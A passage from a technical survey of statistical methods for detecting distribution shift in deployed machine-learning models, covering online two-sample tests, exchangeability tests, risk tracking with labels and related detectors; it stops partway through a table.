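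Podkopaev and Ramdas developed an online version of the classifier two-sample test. The classifier learns to tell reference observations from new ones, as in the batch version, but the analyst doesn't need to hold out any data:

1. A fair coin decides whether the next observation comes from the reference data or the new data.
2. The classifier predicts which it is, and the bettor stakes a share $\lambda$ of the capital on the prediction.
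3. The capital is multiplied by $1 + \lambda$ if the prediction is right and by $1 - \lambda$ if it is wrong.
4. The classifier and the stake are updated, and the next round begins.

If the distributions are the same, every prediction has a 50% chance of being right and the bet is fair. The test rejects at the 5% level when the capital reaches 20. The classifier makes each prediction before it is trained on the answer, so every observation can be used for both testing and training.

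If the accuracy is 57%, the best stake is 14% of the capital, and the capital then grows by about 1% per observation. The table compares the number of predictions that each version needs when the accuracy is constant. Each online figure is $\log 20$ divided by a growth rate. The first uses the rate for the best stake, and the second uses the lowest long-run rate that Podkopaev and Ramdas guarantee for their automatic rule.

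| Accuracy | Batch, 80% power | Online, best stake | Online, guaranteed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 3,900 | 3,700 | 7,500 |
| 57% | 310 | 300 | 610 |
| 70% | 37 | 36 | 75 |

With the best stake, the online test needs about as many observations on average as a batch test with 80% power. The batch figures exclude the observations used for training, which would double them if the data were split evenly between training and testing. The online test is slow at the start because its classifier is untrained and the early bets earn little.

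The automatic rule starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it based on the classifier's results. Earlier online versions in effect staked everything on the classifier's estimated probabilities, so an overconfident classifier could lose most of the capital. Using the classifier's probabilities to size each bet can still improve the test, but Podkopaev and Ramdas note that poor calibration reduces its power. They report that their tests outperform kernel-based online tests on structured data such as images.

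### How long should the window be?

*Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2022) also updates a classifier after each prediction, but measures its accuracy only over a recent window. At every step, the classifier predicts the origin of one reference example and one new example, so a window of $w$ steps contains $2w$ predictions. The detector reports a shift when a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy excludes 50%. With $w = 100$, it needs at least 115 correct predictions out of 200 to report a shift.

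Their guarantee limits the false-alarm rate at each step rather than over the whole stream. With $w = 100$, the detector raises a false alarm at about 4% of steps. An analyst who checked only once every 100 steps would get a false alarm after 2,500 steps on average, and checking every step would produce one sooner.

Jang and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that a detector that limits false alarms over the whole stream can't guarantee that it will detect a shift that begins late. The restarted detectors weaken this argument, because their delay grows only with $\log T$ when they limit the PFA. If they limit the ARL instead, the delay need not grow with $T$ at all. But a window has the advantage of letting the detector identify when the data return to normal.

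The right window length depends on the size of the shift. For 80% power, the window needs about 2,450 steps if the classifier's accuracy after the shift is 52%, about 200 if it is 57%, and about 24 if it is 70%. A window that is too short will usually miss a small shift, but one that is too long delays the detection of a large shift because old predictions dilute the new ones. At 70% accuracy, a window of 24 steps typically reveals the shift after about 20 steps, while a window of 1,000 steps takes about 110.

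CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts and the restarted detectors avoid this choice by considering every possible starting point. Their delay contains a $\log T$ or $\log\gamma$ because their thresholds have to allow for the many starting points.

Jang and colleagues draw reference examples repeatedly from a fixed set, while the new examples are always fresh. In a long-running system, a large network could learn to recognise the repeated examples and exceed 50% accuracy without any shift. A reference set large enough to use each example only once would prevent this.

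After an online alarm, a batch test can measure the size of the change and help explain it. The test should use observations that arrived after the alarm. The ones that triggered the alarm are a biased sample, because the detector stopped when they looked unusual.

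## Should one test for a shift or test the IID assumption directly?

A two-sample test and an exchangeability test can give opposite results on the same data because their null hypotheses differ. The two-sample test assumes that the observations are independent and tests only whether $P^{(1)} = P^{(2)}$. An exchangeability test doesn't assume independence, so it can reject because of a change in the distribution over time, dependence between neighbouring observations, or both.

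A rejection of exchangeability therefore doesn't identify the cause. *WATCH* (2025), which proposes a method for monitoring deployed models, treats an extreme conformal p-value as evidence against exchangeability and hence of a distribution shift. The inference from non-exchangeability to a shift is sound only if the observations are independent. Likewise, a rejection from a two-sample test shows a difference in distribution only if the test's independence assumption holds.

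### What dependence does to a two-sample test

Suppose that each measurement has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, 0.25 with the one before that, and so on. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between measurements $k$ steps apart, the variance of the mean of a large sample is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + 2\sum_{k \geq 1} \rho_k\right).$$

Here the correlations add up to 1, so the variance is three times what it would be for independent data. A z-test that assumes independence uses a standard deviation too small by a factor of $\sqrt 3 \approx 1.73$. It rejects whenever the correctly scaled difference exceeds $1.96/1.73 = 1.13$, which happens 26% of the time instead of 5%. With a correlation of 0.2 between neighbours the false-alarm rate is 11%, and with 0.8 it is 51%. Collecting more data doesn't lower these rates, because the variance ratio doesn't shrink as the sample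 grows.

Setting the threshold by permutation doesn't solve the problem either. Shuffling separates neighbouring observations, so the shuffled copies vary only as much as independent data would. Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, give audio signals, brain recordings and financial series as examples of data with this kind of dependence. Their solution for the MMD test, with two samples of equal size, works as follows:

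1. Pair the $i$-th reference observation with the $i$-th new one, and write the MMD as an average of terms $h(z_i, z_j)$ over all combinations of pairs.
2. Generate a random series whose neighbouring values are similar, for example $W_t = e^{-1/\ell}\,W_{t-1} + \sqrt{1 - e^{-2/\ell}}\;\varepsilon_t$, where the $\varepsilon_t$ are independent standard normal numbers.
3. Multiply each term by $W_i W_j$ and recompute the average. Repeat this many times and use the 95th percentile as the threshold.

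With $\ell = 20$, neighbouring multipliers have a correlation of 0.95, so stretches of similar observations are weighted up or down together and the copies vary about as much as dependent data do. The null hypothesis is now only that a single observation has the same distribution in both series. The false-alarm rate approaches 5% as the samples grow, provided the two series are independent of each other, neither series' distribution changes over time, and the dependence within each fades quickly enough.

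A simpler remedy is to keep only every fifth observation. This reduces the correlation between neighbours from 0.5 to 0.03 and the false-alarm rate to about 6%. But the remaining data are equivalent to only about $n/5$ independent observations, while the full dataset is equivalent to $n/3$.

### Five cases

The table compares the two approaches on five kinds of data, one of them with and without reference data.

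| Data | Two-sample test | Exchangeability test |
|---|---|---|
| Values tend to repeat, but their frequencies are constant | Too many false alarms | Can detect the dependence |
| New data are IID but differ from the training data, and reference data come first | Detects the difference | Detects it if there are enough reference data |
| The same new data without reference data | Cannot run | Has no power |
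| Someone shuffled the whole dataset | Has no power | Has no power |
| Data are exchangeable but not IID | Has no power | Has no power |
| Only the first observation is different | Has almost no power | Usually has almost no power |

In a sequence of zeros and ones that repeats its last value with probability 75%, half of the values are ones throughout, and neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.5. Because of this correlation, a z-test that compares the first 500 values with the next 500 rejects 26% of the time, although the frequencies never change. An exchangeability test should reject here, because Ramdas and colleagues prove that a binary sequence in which each value depends only on the last few is exchangeable only if it is IID or constant. Their e-process eventually grows by about 14% per observation on this sequence.

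New data can differ from the training data and still be IID. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a shift in which the positive class rises from 25% to 75% of cases. A conformal martingale run only on the new data couldn't detect the shift. They then ran 50 simulations with 100 observations from the original distribution placed before the new data. This improved detection, but only a small fraction of the martingales detected the shift, even though it lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

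A two-sample test could easily find this change if it had 100 labelled cases from each period, because the difference between 25% and 75% would be about seven standard errors. The martingale did worse partly because it ranked cases by how well the model predicted their labels rather than by the labels themselves, and partly because it compared new cases with a growing number of other new cases. In the wine experiment by Vovk and colleagues, about 1,100 white wines came before the red ones, and the martingales detected the change easily. Both approaches therefore need a good reference sample.

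If someone shuffles the reference and new data together, neither approach can detect anything. Shuffling each sample separately is riskier, because an exchangeability test on either sample can no longer reveal dependence between neighbouring observations, but the z-test keeps its 26% false-alarm rate. That rate doesn't change because a sample's mean doesn't depend on its order. The analyst therefore has to check for dependence before anyone shuffles the data.

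The coin with an unknown bias of 0.3 or 0.7 gives tosses that are exchangeable but not IID. If the same coin produces all 1,000 tosses, the frequencies in the two halves differ only by chance, and both tests keep their normal false-alarm rates. If a new coin is drawn after 500 tosses, the two coins have different biases half the time, and a two-sample test will almost always detect the difference when there is one. Drawing a new coin also makes the whole sequence non-exchangeable, because two tosses from the same half agree 58% of the time, while two from different halves agree only 50% of the time.

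Suppose the first toss has a 10% chance of heads and later tosses have a 20% chance. Any record of these tosses is at most $0.9/0.8 = 1.125$ times as likely as it would be if every toss had a 20% chance. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore rejects at most 5.6% of the time, however long the record. With continuous measurements, an analyst who suspects the first measurement can do better by using its value as the statistic in a permutation test. If it is the largest of 1,000, the p-value is 0.001. A conformal martingale gains almost nothing, because its first p-value is random and doesn't depend on the first observation.

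When a trustworthy reference sample is available, it is usually best to use both approaches. The analyst first tests each sample for dependence among its observations in the order they were collected, then compares the samples using a threshold that allows for any dependence found. Passing the first test rules out only the kinds of dependence that its statistic can detect.

### Do shift detectors test the IID assumption?

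Vovk and colleagues wrote in 2021 that existing work on detecting dataset shift, such as that of Harel and colleagues, does not test the IID assumption directly. This fairly describes what most shift detectors aim to do, but it is too broad. Vovk and colleagues also use "dataset shift" for any deviation from IID, including dependence between observations, which most shift detectors were not designed to find.

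Harel and colleagues use a permutation test that compares the loss on the time-ordered split with the losses on shuffled splits. This is an exchangeability test. Any two-sample test with a permutation threshold is one too, because its guarantee holds for all exchangeable data.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing* (2017) uses this comparison of losses as a second check. A sensitive monitor first flags a time when the data may have changed, and the permutation test then confirms or dismisses the change. The monitor picks that time because the data look unusual there, and the shuffled copies don't repeat the search, so the permutation test, taken alone, can confirm a change too often when there was none.

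*On the Detection of Concept Changes in Time-Varying Data Stream* (2012) is a clearer counterexample. It detects concept changes by testing exchangeability with martingales, following the method that Vovk and others introduced in 2003.

The e-process and pairwise betting are now alternatives to conformal prediction for testing the IID assumption online. A second claim by Vovk and colleagues, that conformal prediction was the only existing way to do this, is therefore out of date. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) had also described all known online methods as based on conformal martingales.

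Conformal martingales don't test the IID assumption directly either. They test exchangeability, so a shuffled dataset passes even if its observations were never independent.

### Why no test can detect every violation

Ten different numbers have 3,628,800 possible orders. Under exchangeability they are all equally likely, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate can reject at most 181,440 of them. A process that always produces one of the other orders violates exchangeability completely, but the test will never detect it. Designing an exchangeability test means choosing which 5% of the orders to reject. This limit applies to every test, unlike the theorem on the powerlessness of martingales, which concerns only bets by someone who sees all the data.

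More data don't remove the limit, as the deviant first toss shows. Ramdas and colleagues explain that exchangeability can be violated in too many ways, and that some violations are too close to exchangeable data to detect.

Their simulations also show that the violations a test detects depend on the choice of alternatives. They generated zeros and ones that repeat the previous value with probability $1/2 + \delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ shrinks towards zero. The probability of a repeat falls from 55.6% at observation 10,000 to 50.8% at observation 1,000,000. Their e-process, whose alternatives are Markov chains, kept growing, although more slowly than on a chain with constant probabilities. They then used the same $\delta_t$ to make ones slightly more likely in independent tosses. The frequency of ones changed over time, but the e-process gave no evidence against exchangeability.

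An analyst can cover more alternatives by dividing the capital among several bettors, though each additional bettor leaves less for the others. To detect a single change, Ramdas and colleagues suggest a series of bettors who each discard their estimate of the frequency of ones at a different point, the first at observation 2, the next at 4, then 8, 16 and so on. If the frequency changes at observation 1,000, the bettors who restart at 512 and 1,024 profit most.

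If the observations within each sample are IID, the power of the MMD two-sample test with a characteristic kernel approaches 1 as the samples grow, for any fixed difference in distribution. No exchangeability test has such a general guarantee. The two-sample test has one because the IID assumption rules out every other kind of pattern in the order of the data.

### Harmless patterns in the order

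An exchangeability test can also reject because of a pattern that doesn't matter. Public transport is busier on workdays than at weekends, and *The Window Dilemma* (2026) classes such repeating patterns as "reoccurring drift". A model trained on both kinds of day may predict both well, but the order of the data still carries information.

More data make this problem worse. If a stream alternates forever between a coin with a 10% chance of heads and one with a 40% chance, in blocks of equal length, the e-process is certain to reject eventually. But if the stream changes only once, the e-process's evidence eventually fades.

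A two-sample test avoids the problem if both samples cover whole cycles. The analyst can compare one full week with another, or this Monday with earlier Mondays. Comparing a weekend with workdays would produce the same unwanted alarm.

In online tests, shuffling the data within batches, as Vovk and colleagues recommend, can hide some cycles. If each batch contains one day of data, shuffling mixes the morning observations with the night ones, so the test can't use the daily cycle as evidence. Hiding a weekly cycle as well requires batches of a week.

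Shuffling has three costs:

- The test has to wait for the batch to fill. If a fault begins early in a weekly batch, the test sees the first affected observation several days later.
- A fault that occurs at the same hour every day can look like part of the normal variation within a batch.
- Shuffling dilutes dependence without removing it. If neighbouring measurements have a correlation of 0.5, shuffling batches of 100 leaves a correlation of about 0.02 between any two measurements in a batch. A one-sided serial-correlation test then needs about 15,000 observations to reach 80% power, compared with about 25 before shuffling.

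The batch averages still vary as much after shuffling as before. A test that compares whole batches can therefore detect the dependence that shuffling hides from tests of neighbouring values, but that dependence can also cause a false alarm.

Another way to remove a cycle is to rank each observation only among earlier ones with the same label, as *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) does. The paper also computes a second set of p-values from the labels alone. The product of the two resulting capitals is a valid martingale under exchangeability. If the product is 60, for example, a factor of 30 might come from changes within the classes and a factor of 2 from changes in the class frequencies.

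An analyst could use the hour of the day in place of the label and rank each score only among earlier scores from the same hour. The p-values would then stay uniform under a regular daily cycle, provided that the scores were otherwise independent. However, each score would be compared with far fewer others.

### When the monitored model produces the scores

Some models keep learning after deployment, which can make their errors non-exchangeable even if the data are exchangeable. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with three large forecasting models that predict the next 96 values of a series. They kept these models fixed and added an adapter, a small model that corrects the forecasts by learning from recent errors. A conformal martingale monitored the same errors and triggered a protective response when its capital reached 20.

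Han and colleagues used five public data streams, including electricity use, traffic and weather. With no artificial faults in the data, all 135 runs of the monitored system raised at least one alarm. Ville's inequality doesn't apply to this monitor, because it compares each score only with recent ones and resets its capital after an alarm. So they also ran a standard conformal martingale on recorded scores. It reached the threshold in all 180 runs, although the expected number under exchangeability is at most 9.

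One cause is overlap between forecasts. A forecast made at noon and another made one step later share 95 of the 96 values used to score them, so their scores have a correlation of about 0.99 even if the model is perfect. Han and colleagues tested this in a simulation with a correct model and constant conditions. The capital reached the threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when every forecast had fresh data and in 58 or 59 when forecasts overlapped, depending on the random numbers used to break ties.

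Using only every 96th score removes the overlap. Han and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee in the simulation with a correct model. On the real streams, the share of recorded sequences that reached the threshold fell from 63–67% to 3–4%. This drop doesn't prove that the remaining scores are exchangeable, and using fewer scores also gives the test less power.

The monitor can also raise alarms because the adapter itself is learning. In a second simulation, conditions again stayed constant, but the adapter had to learn how noisy the data were. The monitor raised between 33 and 42 alarms in each of the 60 runs. As the noise estimate improved, the average score rose from 90.2 to 96.1, so new scores tended to be larger than old ones. Even when Han and colleagues shuffled the input data, the full system raised alarms in all 60 runs, compared with 1 of 60 when the adapter did not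 adjust its settings.

Starting the noise estimate at its true value reduced the number of runs with alarms to 2 of 60. A standard autocorrelation test still detected dependence in 58 of these runs, so the martingale had missed it.

On the real streams, alarms occurred even without learning. Fixing the noise estimate made no difference. The errors of the original forecasting models, without any adapter, reached the threshold in 39 of 45 runs or in all 45, depending on how Han and colleagues scaled the errors. On four of the five streams, the dependence was present before any adaptation.

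An adapter can also hide a real change from a monitor that tracks its errors. After an artificial lasting change, the adapter corrected its forecasts within 96 steps and its errors returned to normal, while the unadapted model's errors stayed high. An e-detector raised an alarm on the unadapted model's errors within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the matching runs without a change. It raised no alarms on the adapter's errors.

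This is a good reason to keep an unadapted copy of the model and monitor its errors too. However, the e-detector's guarantee on the average run length (ARL) doesn't cover such dependent errors, so the absence of false alarms is only an observation. The 45 runs also cover only three models on five streams, with three random seeds each, and all use the same adapter and 96-step forecasts.

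## Does a detected shift mean that the model has got worse?

A detected shift does not necessarily mean that the model has got worse. A shift detector tests for a difference between distributions, while a model's accuracy is how often its predictions match the true labels, and either can change without the other. Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift harmful if it raises the model's risk (its expected loss) by more than a tolerance that the analyst sets in advance, and benign otherwise.

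In one example of a benign shift, two classes of points in the plane have centres four standard deviations apart, and the share of class 1 falls from 70% to 30%. A KS test on the horizontal coordinate would nearly always detect this with 100 observations in each sample, because the largest gap between the true cumulative distributions is 0.38 and the test's threshold is 0.19. But the classes hardly overlap, so the error rate of the best classifier for the original data rises only from about 2% to about 3%.

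A similar shift raises the error rate more when the centres are only two standard deviations apart. If class 1 originally makes up 25% of the data, the best classifier is wrong 13% of the time. Its error rate doubles to 26% if the share of class 1 rises to 75%, but drops to 9% if the share falls to 10%. A label shift can therefore improve a model's accuracy.

A detector can also miss a shift that makes the model worse, which is more dangerous than flagging a harmless one. Suppose every label in a two-class problem flips while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. A model that was right 90% of the time is now right 10% of the time. Its inputs, predictions and confidence have the same distribution as before, so a detector that uses only these can't detect the change. If only a random 20% of the labels flip, accuracy falls to 74%, and the detector still can't detect the change.

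### Why estimating accuracy without labels needs an assumption

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that more data doesn't solve this problem. Even if an analyst knows the old distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs exactly, they can work out the new accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if some assumption about the shift leaves a single possible $P(Y \mid X)$ for the new data. Covariate shift and label shift are two such assumptions, and they can give different accuracies.

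In the influenza example from the first section, 5% of patients have influenza and 23.5% have a fever. Even among patients with a fever, only 19% have influenza, so a model that sees only fevers does best by always predicting "no influenza". It is wrong for 5% of patients. Now suppose that the share of patients with a fever rises to 41%:

- Under covariate shift, 19% of patients with a fever still have influenza, and the model is wrong for 8% of all patients.
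- Under label shift, influenza must have risen to 30% of patients to produce so many fevers, and the model is wrong for 30%.

Nobody can tell from the fevers alone which is true, so no method can get both cases right. Garg and colleagues conclude that every method of estimating accuracy without labels depends on an assumption, even if its designers never state it.

Such methods can still work well on common shifts. Garg and colleagues propose one called Average Thresholded Confidence. If a model is wrong on 10% of the validation data, the analyst finds the confidence level that 10% of the validation examples fall below. If 18% of the new examples fall below that level, the method estimates an error rate of 18% on the new data.

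On natural variations of ImageNet, these estimates differed from the true accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.2 points for a method based on how often two separately trained models disagree. The estimates were worse when familiar classes contained new kinds of objects. On four datasets of this type, the average error was between 7 and 18 points, though the other methods did even worse. If every label flipped, the model's confidence would not change, so the estimated accuracy would still be 90%.

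### Tracking the risk with labels

If the true labels eventually become known, the analyst can measure the loss directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas do this as follows:

1. Choose a bounded loss, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$.
2. From a held-out sample of the original data, compute an upper confidence bound $\hat U$ on the original risk.
3. After each new label, update a lower confidence bound $\hat L_t$ on the model's risk since deployment.
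4. Raise an alarm if $\hat L_t > \hat U + \varepsilon$.

The upper bound fails with probability at most $\delta_S$. The lower bound has to hold at all times at once, and the probability that it ever fails is at most $\delta_T$. If the shift is benign, a false alarm requires at least one of the two bounds to fail, so

$$P(\text{the detector ever raises a false alarm}) \leq \delta_S + \delta_T.$$

Setting both to 2.5% gives a PFA of at most 5%.

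The analyst can compute the lower bound with bets like those in the earlier sections. For each candidate value $m$ of the risk, a bettor starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the true risk is higher. Each case multiplies the capital by $1 + \lambda(\text{loss} - m)$. If the risk is $m$, the bet is fair, and the capital has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40. The analyst can therefore rule out every $m$ for which the capital has reached 40, and the lower bound is the smallest value that remains.

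In the example with overlapping classes, the original error rate is 12.7%. Podkopaev and Ramdas use 1,000 held-out cases, which puts the upper bound on that rate about 2.5 points higher. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound on the new error rate has to exceed about 20.2%. A bettor with the best possible stake needs about 380 labelled cases to reach that level if the new error rate is 26%, and about 17 if it is 50%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related change detector and also finds that the expected delay depends inversely on how much the shift raises the risk.

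The method can also miss harmful shifts. An error rate of 19% is harmful by the analyst's own definition, because it exceeds 17.7%, but the lower bound will probably stay below 19% forever and so never reach 20.2%. The analyst can narrow the gap between 17.7% and 20.2% only with a larger held-out sample from the original data, not with more labels from the new data.

### Gradual and late changes

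The bets described above assume that the risk stays constant after deployment. Podkopaev and Ramdas also use a bound that allows the risk to change from case to case, provided that the cases are independent. With this bound, the method tracks the running risk, which is the average risk of all cases since deployment. In a simulation, they raised the share of class 1 from 25% to 85% in steps of 10 percentage points, with 200 cases at each step, and the method consistently detected the harm.

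The running risk responds slowly to a late change. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate for 10,000 cases and a 30% error rate from then on. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm threshold is 15%, and the running risk doesn't exceed it until 3,333 more cases have arrived, even if the analyst knows every error rate exactly. To avoid this delay, the analyst can start a new test at every case. This controls the ARL instead of the PFA, and an ARL of at least 10,000 cases requires an error probability of 0.01% for each test.

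Podkopaev and Ramdas compared their approach with conformal martingales on two slow drifts. The share of class 1 rose from 10% to 45% in the first and from 50% to 85% in the second. The error rate of the classifier, which was built for a share of 25%, stayed at or below about 18% in the first drift but reached 29% in the second. The martingales behaved similarly in both, although their conformity score used the true labels and reflected how well the model predicted them. Conformal martingales compare new cases with earlier ones, not with the accuracy the model had before deployment.

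### Experiments with altered images

Podkopaev and Ramdas also trained a network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on altered ones, with the alarm's tolerance set at 10 points. Motion blur and zigzag lines drawn across the digits were mostly harmless. The only change that consistently triggered an alarm was moving the digits within the image, which a person would probably find the least disturbing. They got the same result with five separately trained networks.

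A second experiment monitored prediction sets for CIFAR-10 photographs. The sets were designed to miss the true label at most 10% of the time, and an increase in the miss rate of more than 5 percentage points counted as harmful. Of three strengths of artificial fog, only the strongest consistently caused an alarm. Larger sets, designed to miss the true label at most 5% of the time, made the fog less harmful, but the strongest fog still caused alarms.

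### Late and missing labels

Risk tracking also works when labels arrive late or in batches. The analyst updates the bound when they arrive, and the false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the alarm comes later. If a company learns only after 37 days whether a customer has left, and then receives 100 labels a day, the 380 labels in the example above take about 41 days to collect. Podkopaev and Ramdas did not measure the effect of such delays in their experiments.

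Missing labels can do more harm than late ones. If a bank investigates only the payments that look suspicious, it learns the model's error rate on those payments, which can differ greatly from the rate on all payments. The confidence bounds don't account for this difference.

When labels are scarce because they are expensive, the analyst can label a small random sample and supplement it with predictions. This is the approach of Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. A second model, such as a large language model, supplies artificial labels for all the cases, and the true labels correct its bias:

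$$\text{risk} \approx \underbrace{\eta\,\tilde R_{\text{unlabelled}}}_{\text{artificial labels}} + \underbrace{\hat R_{\text{labelled}} - \eta\,\tilde R_{\text{labelled}}}_{\text{correction}}.$$

Here $\hat R$ is the average loss computed with true labels, $\tilde R$ is the average loss computed with artificial labels, and $\eta$ controls how much the estimate relies on the artificial labels. Suppose $\eta = 1$ and the artificial labels give an error rate of 12% on 5,000 unlabelled cases. On 200 labelled cases, the artificial labels give an error rate of 11%, but the true labels give 16%. The estimated error rate is then $12 + 16 - 11 = 17\%$.

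This estimate is correct on average, however bad the artificial labels are. If the labels are good, it also varies less than an estimate based on the 200 labelled cases alone, so the lower bound can reach the alarm threshold sooner. If the labels are bad, the analyst can set $\eta$ close to zero, as long as the choice uses only earlier data. The deployed model's own predictions aren't useful as artificial labels for estimating its error rate, because they would always match and both artificial error rates would be zero. Zhang and colleagues report faster and more accurate detection than with existing methods in image classification, language model monitoring, and telecommunications.

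### Training models to disagree

Even without labels, an analyst can still ask whether the training data determine the right predictions for the new inputs. Suppose a clinic trained a model of heart-disease risk on patients aged 30 to 49. Many models fit these patients equally well. They all make much the same prediction for a new 40-year-old, but their predictions for an 80-year-old differ, and the training data give no reason to trust one over another.

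Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called the Detectron:

1. Take the deployed classifier $f$ and a set of $m$ new, unlabelled observations.
2. Train another classifier of the same type to predict the labels of the original training data correctly, while disagreeing with $f$ on as many of the new observations as possible.
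3. Train further classifiers to disagree with $f$ on the observations where the earlier ones still agree with it. Record the share of new observations on which at least one classifier disagrees.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with held-out observations from the original distribution, and test whether the share is higher for the new ones.

When there are only two classes, the analyst can train for disagreement by flipping the labels that $f$ predicts. With $N$ classes, the loss on a new observation $x$ is

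$$-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c \neq f(x)} \log \hat y_c,$$

where $\hat y_c$ is the probability that the new classifier gives to class $c$. The loss is smallest when the classifier divides all the probability equally between the classes that $f$ did not predict.

Disagreement on the new observations must not reduce accuracy on the training data, so Ginsberg and colleagues weight each of the $m$ new observations by $1/(m+1)$. Disagreeing on all $m$ of them then counts for less than one correct prediction on the training data.

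They prove a theorem for a simpler version, which measures disagreement on $n$ further observations from each distribution that no classifier has trained on. If there is no shift, the new observations and the original ones are equally likely to produce more disagreements, and sometimes the numbers are tied. The probability that the new ones produce more is therefore at most

$$\frac12\left(1 - 4^{-n}\binom{2n}{n}\right),$$

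which is 41% for $n = 10$. A higher probability implies a covariate shift. The Detectron doesn't meet the conditions of this theorem, because setting observations aside would leave too few for small samples. It measures disagreement on the same observations it trains on and relies on the comparison in step 4 instead.

Ginsberg and colleagues report that the Detectron detects covariate shift better than earlier methods on image and tabular data, especially with as few as ten new observations. They assume that $P(Y \mid X)$ doesn't change. If every label flipped but the inputs stayed the same, the classifiers would disagree no more than before, so the Detectron would miss the change.

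When two models disagree about an 80-year-old, the deployed one may still be right. The test shows that the training data no longer support the deployed model's predictions. That is a good reason to collect labels, but it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen.

Models can also agree and all be wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a cluster of points from class 0 surrounded by a ring from class 1. The training data included only the right-hand part of the ring, so logistic regression could separate the classes with a straight line. The new data included the whole ring, and the model misclassified about a third of all points. This is a pure covariate shift, and risk tracking detected it after a few labels. A disagreement test based on logistic regression would reveal little about the left-hand side of the ring. Any straight line that separates the cluster from the right-hand part leaves the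 left-hand part on the same side as the cluster, so all the models make the same mistake. More flexible models could disagree there, although overly flexible ones can disagree almost anywhere.

### Identifying the kind of change online

Online tests can also distinguish between kinds of shift if labels are available. In Vovk's test for concept shift, described in the previous section, only the bettor who uses the label frequencies should profit from a label shift.

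The other bettor looks for changes within the classes. Profits by this bettor are harder to interpret, because Vovk's "concept shift" is a change in $P(X \mid Y)$, not in $P(Y \mid X)$. If a clinic begins to treat pensioners, its heart-disease patients become older on average, and this bettor can profit. But the risk of heart disease at each age has not changed, so this is a covariate shift in the sense used here.

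WATCH, the monitoring method that Drew Prinster and colleagues published in 2025, is designed to tolerate mild covariate shift. It gives more weight to earlier observations whose inputs have become more common. For the first observation after a covariate shift, the weighted conformal p-value is

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{i:\,a_i < a_n} w_i + \theta_n \sum_{i:\,a_i = a_n} w_i}{\sum_{i \leq n} w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the density ratio of the new inputs to the old ones at $x_i$. Later observations need more complicated weights, because the earlier data then come from both distributions.

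Suppose that 90 of 100 earlier patients were under 50, and that half of new patients are. Each earlier patient under 50 then has a weight of 0.56, and each older one a weight of 5. If five earlier patients, all over 50, had larger prediction errors than a new patient, the new patient's error is among the largest 6% without weights. With weights, those five patients make up about 25% of the total weight, so the error is no longer unusual.

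If the weights are correct and $P(Y \mid X)$ has not changed, the p-values remain uniform and a bettor can't expect to profit. A concept shift can make the p-values non-uniform. WATCH also monitors the inputs alone, which helps to distinguish a concept shift from inputs so different that reweighting can't correct for them. For example, patients of an age that the clinic had never treated before would need an infinite weight. The analyst has to estimate the weights, and poor estimates can cause false alarms.

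### Ignoring permitted changes

Sometimes the analyst knows in advance which changes to ignore. A wildlife camera records different animals by day and by night, so a batch of night images differs from a reference sample that covers all 24 hours. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes a test in which the analyst names a context $C$, such as the time of day, whose distribution is allowed to change. The null hypothesis is that the data have the same distribution as before within every context that occurs in the new batch.

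An ordinary permutation test would fail here, because shuffling the labels "reference" and "new" would spread the night images evenly over both samples. Cobb and Van Looveren use a different procedure:

1. Train a classifier to estimate the probability that an observation is new from its context alone.
2. Compute a version of the MMD that compares mainly observations with similar contexts, averaged over contexts from the new batch.
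3. Reassign the labels at random, using the probabilities from step 1, and recompute the statistic. Repeat this many times to get a p-value.

If 80% of the night images are new, about 80% of them are also labelled "new" in each random copy. The copies therefore have the same difference in context as the original data, so this difference can't make the original stand out from them.

In one simulation, each measurement was normally distributed around its context, so less varied contexts produced less varied measurements. Even a slight narrowing caused ordinary two-sample tests to raise far too many false alarms, while the context-aware test controlled its false-alarm rate. Cobb and Van Looveren then tested ImageNet photographs in six broad classes, using a model's own predictions as the context. The test was meant to allow changes in the proportions of the classes but detect changes in the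 photographs within them. When the photographs changed in one or two classes, the context-aware test generally detected this better than an ordinary MMD test. When they changed in three or more, the two tests did about equally well.

The method needs reference data for every context in the new batch, so it can't test night images if the reference sample contains only daytime ones. If the model performs badly at night, a larger share of night images lowers its overall accuracy, but Cobb and Van Looveren designed the test to ignore this change. To look for concept shift instead, the analyst can use the inputs as the context and test the labels. DetectShift also tests for concept shift, but by another method.

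### Population changes and broken pipelines

The same change in the inputs can also have different causes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If the recorded listening time falls, subscribers may be listening less, in which case more of them will probably leave. Or the software may have failed to match some subscribers to their listening records and entered zeros. Those subscribers are no more likely to leave than before, but the model receives false information about them.

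Existing methods for estimating performance usually assume one of these causes. Importance weighting gives more weight to labelled reference cases that resemble the new ones, which is right if the population has changed. Optimal transport matches each new case to a reference case and copies its label, which is right if only the way cases are recorded has changed. The table shows how far each estimate of the F1 score was from the true value. The F1 score combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

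| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
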